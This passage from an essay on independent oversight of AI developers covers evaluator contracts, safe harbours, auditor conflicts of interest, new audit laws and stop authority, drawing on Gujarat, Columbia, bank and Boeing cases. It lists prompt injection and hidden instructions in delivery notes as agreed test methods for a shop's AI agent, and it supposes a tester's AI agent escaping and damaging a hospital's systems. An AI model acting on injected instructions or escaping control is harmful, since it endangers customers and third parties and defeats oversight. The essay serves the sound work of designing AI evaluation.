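| Scope | The version of the agent due for launch, the database's permission checks, the refund screen and the logs, all in a test copy with invented customers |
| Exclusions | Live customer data, the payment company's systems and the model supplier's servers |
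| Permission | The head of product (the sponsor) and the head of technology sign. The model supplier consents in writing to hostile messages sent through its API |
| Methods | False identities, prompt injection and instructions hidden in delivery notes, but no attempts to crash the service |
| Stopping the test | The consultant stops if she sees live customer data. The head of technology decides when she may resume |
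| Access | The shop provides working accounts by March 1. Each day of delay moves later dates by a day |
| Dates | Planning on March 1–2, planned tests on March 3–16, exploratory tests on March 17–19, writing on March 22–24, retest on April 12–13 |
| Deliverables | Test plan on March 2, full report on March 24, retest report on April 13 |
| Severity | Critical: an outsider can read another customer's records or obtain an unconfirmed refund. High: an attacker could do so only with an employee's help. Low: anything else. The consultant assigns the rating |
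| Escalation | The consultant sends a critical finding to the sponsor within 24 hours. If no risk owner accepts it within five working days of receipt, she sends it to the chair of the board's risk committee |
| Other findings | A risk owner acknowledges high findings within ten working days and low findings by the retest |
| Outside the scope | The consultant reports anything serious that she notices but doesn't test it without a signed amendment |
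| Confidentiality | The consultant may share findings with the sponsor, the head of technology, the risk committee and anyone to whom the law requires her to report |
| Payment | $24,000 for the full report and $6,000 on April 13, even if the shop isn't ready for the retest |
| Ending early | The shop pays for days worked and receives all findings. The escalation and confidentiality terms continue |

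Suppose the consultant gets the agent to reveal another customer's address on Wednesday, March 10. She tells the sponsor the next day. A risk owner can accept the finding by signing for it and either setting a repair date or recording a risk acceptance. If nobody has signed by the end of Thursday, March 18, which is more than five weeks before the launch, she writes to the chair of the risk committee.

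A missing signature is enough for the consultant to escalate, so she doesn't need to prove that anyone ignored her. She writes directly to the chair so the sponsor can't soften the message. The clause names the chair because the full committee may not meet until after the launch.

The clause doesn't let her stop the launch, and the sponsor could still prevent escalation by signing a risk acceptance himself. The shop could remove that option by requiring the chief executive's signature for any critical risk it doesn't plan to fix before launch.

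### The failure nobody put in the contract

If the contract specifies clear deliverables, the shop knows what it will receive for its $30,000, and the consultant gets paid even if she finds nothing. PTES warns that scope creep, the gradual addition of work that nobody agreed to pay for, can put a testing company out of business.

But the shop can write only the questions it has thought of. Suppose the consultant notices in the logs that the agent's conversations also go to a dashboard for sellers, where any seller might be able to read customers' complaints and home addresses. The dashboard is outside the contract's scope, so she could ignore it, deliver every document on time and still collect her full fee.

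The cheapest remedy is to require her to report what she notices outside the scope. In this case she would write two sentences about the dashboard and attach the log entry. She wouldn't log in as a seller to check, because she doesn't have permission to test the dashboard. The shop would then have a warning to investigate, but not yet a proven weakness. The requirement also does nothing about problems she never comes across.

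Days reserved for exploration give her time to look for such problems. They take time from the planned tests, but the client may lose less than it expects, because planned testing usually finds less in its later days than in its earlier ones.

For example, suppose that the planned tests could reveal ten weaknesses and that each day of testing has a 15% chance of finding any one that remains. Four other weaknesses are of kinds nobody expected, and each exploratory day has a 10% chance of finding any one of these. The expected number of findings from 13 days of planned tests is:

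10 × (1 − 0.85^13) ≈ 8.8

With ten planned days and three exploratory days, it is:

10 × (1 − 0.85^10) + 4 × (1 − 0.90^3) ≈ 8.0 + 1.1 = 9.1

With these invented numbers, three exploratory days is the best choice, because a fourth would lose slightly more than it gained. The advantage in the total is small, but the client wouldn't have known to look for the extra findings. A client can't know in advance how many unexpected weaknesses it has, so it can start with a few days and reserve more next time if they prove useful. The contract must also let the consultant use those days to test things beyond the original list, or the consultant will spend them repeating planned tests.

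A right to request more access helps when the consultant has a lead she can't follow. The shop's owner might sign an amendment that lets her into the seller dashboard the next morning. For embedded assessments at AI developers, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. A right to ask does little on its own, since anyone can ask. Requiring the client to answer by a deadline and give written reasons for refusing makes it harder to refuse, especially if the consultant can list refusals in her report.

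Under a retainer, the client pays for a certain number of days each month and decides with the consultant how to use them. This suits a product that changes often, because the consultant can return whenever the model changes, or look into the dashboard next month, without negotiating a new contract. But with no final deliverable, it is harder to tell whether the client is getting its money's worth. The consultant also has a conflict of interest, because she has more to lose from annoying a client that pays her every month.

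Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This makes sense for a frontier AI developer, because its staff often can't predict what a new model will do. For a small company with one product, the contract probably needs only a fixed question, a few days for exploration and the duty to report.

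### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing within an agreed scope. It protects a consultant if, for example, an approved attack exposes more records than expected. It binds only those who sign it, so the shop can promise not to sue her but can't promise that the payment company won't. Similarly, Iowa's court administration couldn't stop a county sheriff from arresting its testers.

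Many people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which may violate the terms of service. The developer could close the account or threaten to sue, so a cautious researcher may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits by the developer, and a technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts for doing that research. The technical safe harbour matters because a developer can stop a study without suing, by closing the researcher's account before the trials are finished.

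Developers reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack sends much the same messages whether he plans to publish the result or use it. Developers could therefore require researchers to register beforehand or to report serious weaknesses privately before publishing them. But registration also lets a company turn away its critics, unless someone independent decides who qualifies.

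In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to introduce targeted safe harbours, so a tester shouldn't assume that a particular developer offers one. They want to protect only testers who follow established best practices, and to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm a test causes. For instance, if a tester's AI agent escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the developer's promise not to sue shouldn't prevent the hospital from seeking compensation.

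Before starting, a tester should check whether the developer's promise to protect testers covers harmful model behaviour as well as ordinary software flaws. A policy written for security researchers may protect someone who finds a way to steal passwords, but not someone who gets the model to explain how to make a weapon. The tester should also check whether the promise protects her account and lets her publish her findings if the developer never replies.

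## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A contract can give a consultant good access and a way to escalate past her sponsor, but it can't make the client hire her again. If she expects to lose next year's work over a harsh report, she has a reason to soften it. She can do that without lying, by rating a borderline finding as high instead of critical, or by stopping her tests once she has enough material for a respectable report.

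Letting the client choose the evaluator can cause the same problem even if every evaluator is honest. Some evaluators look harder than others, and a client that wants a clean report can hire one who usually finds little. Over time, the stricter evaluators lose business.

Outsiders often can't tell an accurate report from a lenient one when the evidence is confidential, and a danger that an evaluator missed may not cause an accident for years. This weakens the usual reply that evaluators need a reputation for accuracy because nobody would pay for a report that investors and regulators don't believe.

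### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to cause heavy pollution. Each plant hired and paid an outside auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. An audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

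Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules while the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

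Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same checks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particles in smoke as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

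Across all pollutants, the engineers found that 56% of readings at plants under the old rules met the limit. The auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, this gap shrank to about five points, and false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the new scheme did more than attract more honest auditors.

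About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, so the true effect could be very small. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

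J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports that plants cut air and water pollution by 28%. The paper shows a clear pattern only for water. The fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The share of readings that met the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the pollution board penalized extreme violations far more often. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits gave the board accurate findings, but plants reduced pollution only where they expected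 the board to act on those findings.

### Which change made auditors honest?

The experiment can't show the effect of each change, because every plant under the new rules got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else might have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a back-check at another such plant, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Higher income alone probably didn't make auditors honest, since audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the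 extra money whichever rules a plant was under.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the changes may depend on one another. Suppose an auditor expects to lose $40,000 in future profits if she reports a violation, and a back-check would expose a false report 20% of the time. For honesty to pay, the penalty for a false report must be more than:

$40,000 / 0.20 = $200,000

If someone other than the plant assigns an auditor's next job, she doesn't lose future work by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports. But without back-checks, an auditor with guaranteed work could still save money by inventing readings, or take a bribe from the plant.

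Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years, and in the longer run auditors might start colluding with the engineers who check them.

The pollution board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. It put them into practice in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can pick a lenient one.

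Applying the 80% figure to AI would be a mistake. Pollution has a legal limit, and two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings, but two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, and nobody can measure the right answer. This makes it hard to pay AI evaluators for accuracy. Back-checks are more practical, since a second team could rerun a fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model and see whether it gets the same results and severity ratings.

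### How AI evaluators get their money

Companies usually pay the penetration testers who test them. Several of the best-known AI evaluators avoid this. METR says it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI models, though it does accept free model access and tokens, which customers normally pay for, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Transluce has a similar arrangement for its pilot at OpenAI, while Goodfire's work there looks more like an ordinary contractor's.

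An evaluator that refuses fees has to raise money elsewhere. Donors don't lose sales when a model fails a test, but they may have strong opinions about AI. An evaluator might hesitate to publish a reassuring result that disappoints them. Governments pay for the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public funding protects their staff from commercial pressure, although a government may want its AI industry to grow.

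Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the auditors are. Insurers are a promising source because an insurer that covers AI accidents loses money if an audit misses a danger. But insurers may prefer to exclude such accidents from their policies, and then they would have little reason to pay for audits.

Refusing payment also doesn't remove other conflicts of interest. METR has advised developers on their safety policies, and it reviews developers' risk assessments. If it helped write a policy, it would find that policy harder to judge impartially.

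### Matching the remedy to the conflict

If an evaluator hopes for repeat business, someone other than the client should decide who gets the next job. In AI, each developer could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from an approved list. Gujarat's yearly assignments would be too short, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year term with no renewal would give the evaluator time to learn the systems without giving her a reason to please the developer.

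Brundage and colleagues don't go that far, but they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who accepts less access. Evaluators have begun to coordinate on this themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for them to be credible. These conditions are useful only if evaluators turn down work that doesn't meet them, because otherwise a company can hire an evaluator who accepts less.

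Assigning evaluators to developers wouldn't remove the conflict of interest for an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer, because her report could affect whether it hires her. The standard remedy is a cooling-off period, during which she can't take a job there. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions, so that someone who has just left a developer couldn't immediately audit AI companies either. Otherwise, she might have to judge decisions she helped make.

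Cooling-off periods can also benefit the developer. Charnock and colleagues list them among the ways to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods can't go straight to a competitor. A developer that doesn't want outsiders in its offices may therefore accept this restriction more readily than others.

Familiarity affects even an evaluator with no financial interest in the result. After a year of lunches with the monitoring team, she may accept an explanation she would have checked in her first week. Duflo and colleagues cite research arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, though, changing the incentives made the same audit firms much more truthful, so these ties can evidently be overcome.

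Rotating evaluators limits familiarity, but it also removes people who know the systems. One compromise is to replace two members of a six-person team each year, so that the whole team changes every three years but four members always know the systems. The false reports in Gujarat occurred under old rules that already had a three-year limit, which suggests that rotation can't do much alone. When US lawmakers reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but the lawmakers did not adopt it.

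Dependence on access is harder to fix. METR carried out 19 of the 22 risk assessments listed on its website in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator can study models like these without the developer's cooperation, but she needs it to study an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring. Even an evaluator who charges nothing therefore has to worry about being invited back.

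Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers decide how much to trust an evaluator. METR admitted that good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, which is more useful than a general assurance of independence. But readers still can't recover what the evaluator left out. A legal right of access would help more, because the company couldn't punish her for a harsh report by shutting her out.

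### Are there enough evaluators for strict rules?

People who can find weaknesses in a frontier model's safeguards are scarce, and many of them learned how to do it at a frontier developer. Excluding anyone who has had ties to a developer could leave audits to people who are independent but don't know where to look. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. Some of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common, but the shortage would exist anyway.

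How much a rule shrinks the pool of evaluators depends on its wording. Suppose there are 200 qualified people, and 120 of them left one of five developers in the past two years, 24 from each. A rule that barred people from auditing any developer for two years after leaving one would leave 80 people. If the rule barred them only from auditing their former employer, 176 would be available for each audit.

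Under the narrower rule, an evaluator who used to work for a competitor might still own its shares and could profit from a report that delays the evaluated company's launch. Requiring her to sell the shares or decline the job would deal with this without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry.

A cooling-off period after an audit may discourage more people than one before it. A young researcher may decide against becoming an evaluator if two years in the role would keep her out of the best-paid jobs for another two. Paying her during the cooling-off period would help, but someone would have to fund it.

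Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation lacking some of the necessary expertise could use subcontractors or form a consortium. An independent team could then lead the audit and write the conclusions, while a specialist with a declared conflict helped with one technical question. They also propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from poor performers, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Accreditation would let new evaluators show that they are competent and give companies fewer excuses for hiring only people they already know.

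### Who appoints the auditor under the new laws?

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The audits apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

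The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent an explicit deal over the conclusion, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The audit provision doesn't require rotation or a cooling-off period, although the auditor must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved in the audit.

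| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, whatever the result |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Engineers, who repeat 20% of readings | The audit provision requires no recheck |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None |
| What a bad report can lead to | The pollution board can close the plant or cut off its power | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |

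Illinois gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, so she depends less on the developer's goodwill than a voluntary evaluator does. But the developer can restrict her note-taking and require her to read the materials on its premises, which would make it harder for her to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

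The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. She doesn't have to judge whether that framework is good enough, so a company with weak rules could pass by following them. She must also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. At Anthropic, for instance, an auditor might ask what happens when the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive disagree about a launch.

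Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, so readers should usually know that something is missing.

An unfavourable report doesn't automatically stop a release, and the audit provision doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company the audits cover, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue. Executives may worry more about publicity, or about a customer refusing to buy because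 of a bad audit, than about the fine.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027, unless they set another date, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

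An earlier version of AB 1405, from March, would have required auditors to enrol in a registry and banned conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A state agency would have handled reports of misconduct. A registry like this can exclude auditors with obvious conflicts and give the others something to lose if they file false reports. But a registry alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

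The EU's Code of Practice makes its signatories responsible for having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, so each company arranges its own evaluation, much as in Illinois. Unlike Illinois, the European Commission can keep a model off the market after a bad result. It can also appoint its own experts rather than leave the choice to the developer.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores an auditor's findings would be breaking a promise but not the law. The Accord is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois, because the state will let developers comply through federal rules only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

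## Does the power to stop work prevent failures?

An auditor in Illinois will be able to report that an AI developer is breaking the law, but won't be able to halt its next release. The case for giving somebody that power is less obvious than it may seem, because every stop has a downside, and the person who can order one may do it too often, too rarely or never.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

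Suppose that delaying a launch costs $2 million and a failure would cost $50 million, counting the harm to everyone. If the delay lowers the chance of failure by p, it saves p × $50 million on average. Stopping therefore pays when:

p × $50 million > $2 million

p > 0.04

The 4% refers to the risk that the delay removes, not the total risk. If a launch has a 10% chance of failure and the repair would lower it only to 7%, the delay saves an expected $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it costs. A launch with a 5% chance of failure is worth delaying if the repair would bring that below 1%.

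The person who decides also has a personal threshold, which is what she would lose from a delay divided by what she would lose from a failure. A product head who would lose $30,000 of her bonus over a delay and $100,000 over a failure would stop a launch only to avert a risk of more than 30%. If nobody would blame her for a failure, no risk would be high enough. A safety officer who would lose nothing from a delay but could lose her job over a failure has a threshold of zero, so she would stop the launch for any risk. Either of them would apply the 4% threshold only if she would lose 25 times as much from a failure as from a delay.

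Both mistakes can be expensive. Suppose the company plans 100 launches. A delay would lower the chance of failure by ten percentage points for ten of them and by one point for the other 90. The table shows the cost of the delays plus the expected cost of the failures that delays could have prevented.

| Policy | If a failure costs $50 million | If a failure costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every launch | $200 million | $200 million |
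| Stop only the ten riskier launches | $65 million | $470 million |
| Never stop | $95 million | $950 million |

If a failure costs $50 million, the officer who stops everything costs the company more than twice as much as the manager who stops nothing. If it costs $500 million, the threshold for stopping work falls to 0.4%, and the officer is right to stop work every time. A company therefore needs some idea of how bad the worst failure would be before it can decide how cautious to be, and frontier AI developers have little experience on which to base that estimate.

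### A veto or a right to escalate?

A veto lets one person stop work, and nobody can override her, so her threshold for stopping work becomes the company's. If she is blamed for failures but not for needless delays, she will use the veto too often, and managers will look for ways around her, as they do when releases wait in a long queue for security approval.

A right to escalate moves the decision to a senior person who is responsible for both delays and failures, and who should therefore be better at judging when to stop work. But work continues while the evaluator waits for an answer. The senior person may also have promised investors the launch date, and may then judge no better than the product head.

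A temporary stop avoids some of these problems. The specialist can halt work for two days, and a named senior manager can end the halt early only by signing a written decision. If the $2 million is the cost of a four-week delay, spread evenly, two days cost about $143,000. The halt is then worth calling if it has more than a 0.3% chance of averting the failure. The specialist can act on weak evidence and leave the expensive decision to someone who has to weigh both costs. A manager could still discourage the specialist by overruling every halt, but the signed decisions would provide a record.

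All of this assumes that people with the authority to stop work will use it.

### Columbia and the silent safety staff

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

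NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing and managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged without the images that could have shown it. Safety staff belonged to all three groups that dealt with the foam strike, but were "largely silent".

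One reason was that the shuttle programme bought its safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they oversaw. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

Another reason was that the safety staff couldn't do detailed analysis of their own. In meetings, they could either approve the programme's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. An officer in that position would find it hard to use even a veto, because she couldn't answer technical objections.

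NASA had received similar warnings for 17 years. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for funding. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, which would have let it stop any launch.

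A safety officer with a veto might not have saved Columbia. Foam had also struck a shuttle in October 2002, and managers approved the next mission with a justification that the head of Columbia's mission management team later called "lousy" in an email. Nobody discussed the October strike when managers reviewed Columbia's readiness to fly. To use the veto, the officer would have had to know that the foam question was still unresolved.

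The Board's main recommendation therefore went further than a veto and called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's article for FlightGlobal.

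The new authority would also be the only body that could waive a technical standard. NASA's list of critical parts included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The waivers amounted to an exception register without expiry dates, which had grown too large to manage.

### What NASA did next

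The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". NASA put the new technical authority under its chief engineer, who did not answer to the shuttle programme. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that applied before the next flight. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank, so NASA paused flights again.

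The clearest test of the new arrangement came in June 2006, at the readiness review for Discovery's next flight. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching because foam could still come off small ramps on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this reasoning about the crew and did not appeal. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

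The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but two senior people formally objected, and Griffin, as head of the agency, heard them and publicly took responsibility for accepting the risk. None of this had happened with Columbia.

It is harder to tell whether the reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. Before that, it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

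(1 − 2/113)^22 ≈ 0.68

A run like this was likely even if the reforms achieved nothing. The redesigned tank and the in-orbit inspections NASA introduced may also have contributed.

### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Many banks faced the same danger at once in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, so their results can be compared. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether US banks fared better in those years if their chief risk officer had a strong position beforehand. The study covers 372 banks but has reporting-line details for only 85, most of them large. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

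Between July 2007 and December 2008, shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board than at the 72 other banks. Where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 points lower. The paper's figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about 7 to 41 points for the first difference and almost zero to 55 points for the second.

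These large effects depend on 13 banks. If one of the six banks in the second group had lost everything instead of the group's average of 26%, the group's average return would have been 12 points lower.

The second result is also odd. Most of the 72 banks in the comparison had no chief risk officer among their top executives. A bank whose chief executive often ignored its risk officer should do no worse than these. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives pursued growth and neglected risk, but this doesn't explain why having a risk officer would make things worse. Perhaps banks that were taking unusual risks were more likely to create the position.

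Aebi and colleagues found no clear benefit from putting the risk officer on the executive board. Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held during 2006 was associated with returns about five points higher. On these estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

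The main problem is that careful banks may choose strong risk officers. A cautious board might have its risk officer report to it directly and also keep the bank away from risky mortgages. That bank would have survived the crisis without the officer's help. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them. But they acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to separate the officer's influence from the effects of other differences between banks. They also warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce profits in ordinary years, which is similar to stopping too many launches.

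Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, deal with this problem better. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk function, based partly on the chief risk officer's power. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had less tail risk, the danger of extreme losses, in the next. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. Aebi and colleagues note in a summary of the research that these banks had held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities. The risk function may therefore have affected what the banks bought.

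In a 2010 version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a century-old tradition of caution. They also tried to account for a bank's risk affecting its controls. But a new chief executive who dislikes risk might strengthen the risk function and sell dangerous assets in the same year, and some of the resulting fall in risk would still be wrongly attributed to the risk function.

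When regulators push banks to adopt strong controls, whether a bank has them can depend less on how cautious it is. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after such a push, found that boards' practices for deciding how much risk to take were strongly associated with performance and tail risk. Banks could still differ in how willingly they adopted these practices.

These studies tested whether the risk function had high standing, not whether it had a veto. High standing could help a risk officer win an argument as well as block a trade.

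### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design but doesn't have enough staff to check every detail, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. Boeing needs these employees' signatures, and they can refuse to sign. They know the aircraft better than most government inspectors could. But Boeing pays them. From 2009 it also selected them, and they dealt with the FAA largely through Boeing managers.

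Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before each crash, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. He considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

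The committee also published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who represented the FAA. Among respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often anyone signed something they shouldn't have. Still, an employee who fears for her career may avoid using a veto or looking for reasons to use it.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the people Boeing selects need FAA approval, and the FAA must assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers can't stop these employees from talking to the agency, and a supervisor who interferes with their work risks a civil penalty. These changes let the employees bypass their managers and get support from outside the company.

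An expert review ordered by Congress found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The month before, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because the factory had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. That fault was in production rather than in design approval, so it is weak evidence about whether the reforms worked.

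The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In September 2025, it began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing them. This allows a comparison much like the back-checks in Gujarat. If the FAA's inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff do in theirs, the agency has reason to suspect that Boeing's staff are under pressure or aren't looking hard enough.

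### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays its own inspectors, which avoids Boeing's problem. Its resident inspectors work at the plant every day, and federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Charnock and colleagues cite them as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. The NRC has long limited an inspector's time at one plant, usually to seven years.

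A resident inspector can't order a reactor to shut down, but she reports what she finds to superiors at the NRC who can. American slaughterhouses have a stricter arrangement, according to Charnock and colleagues, because nobody may slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. An inspector can therefore stop production by withholding her services. That suits a plant where each stop is short, but shutting down a reactor can cost its owner a lot of money every day.

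In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

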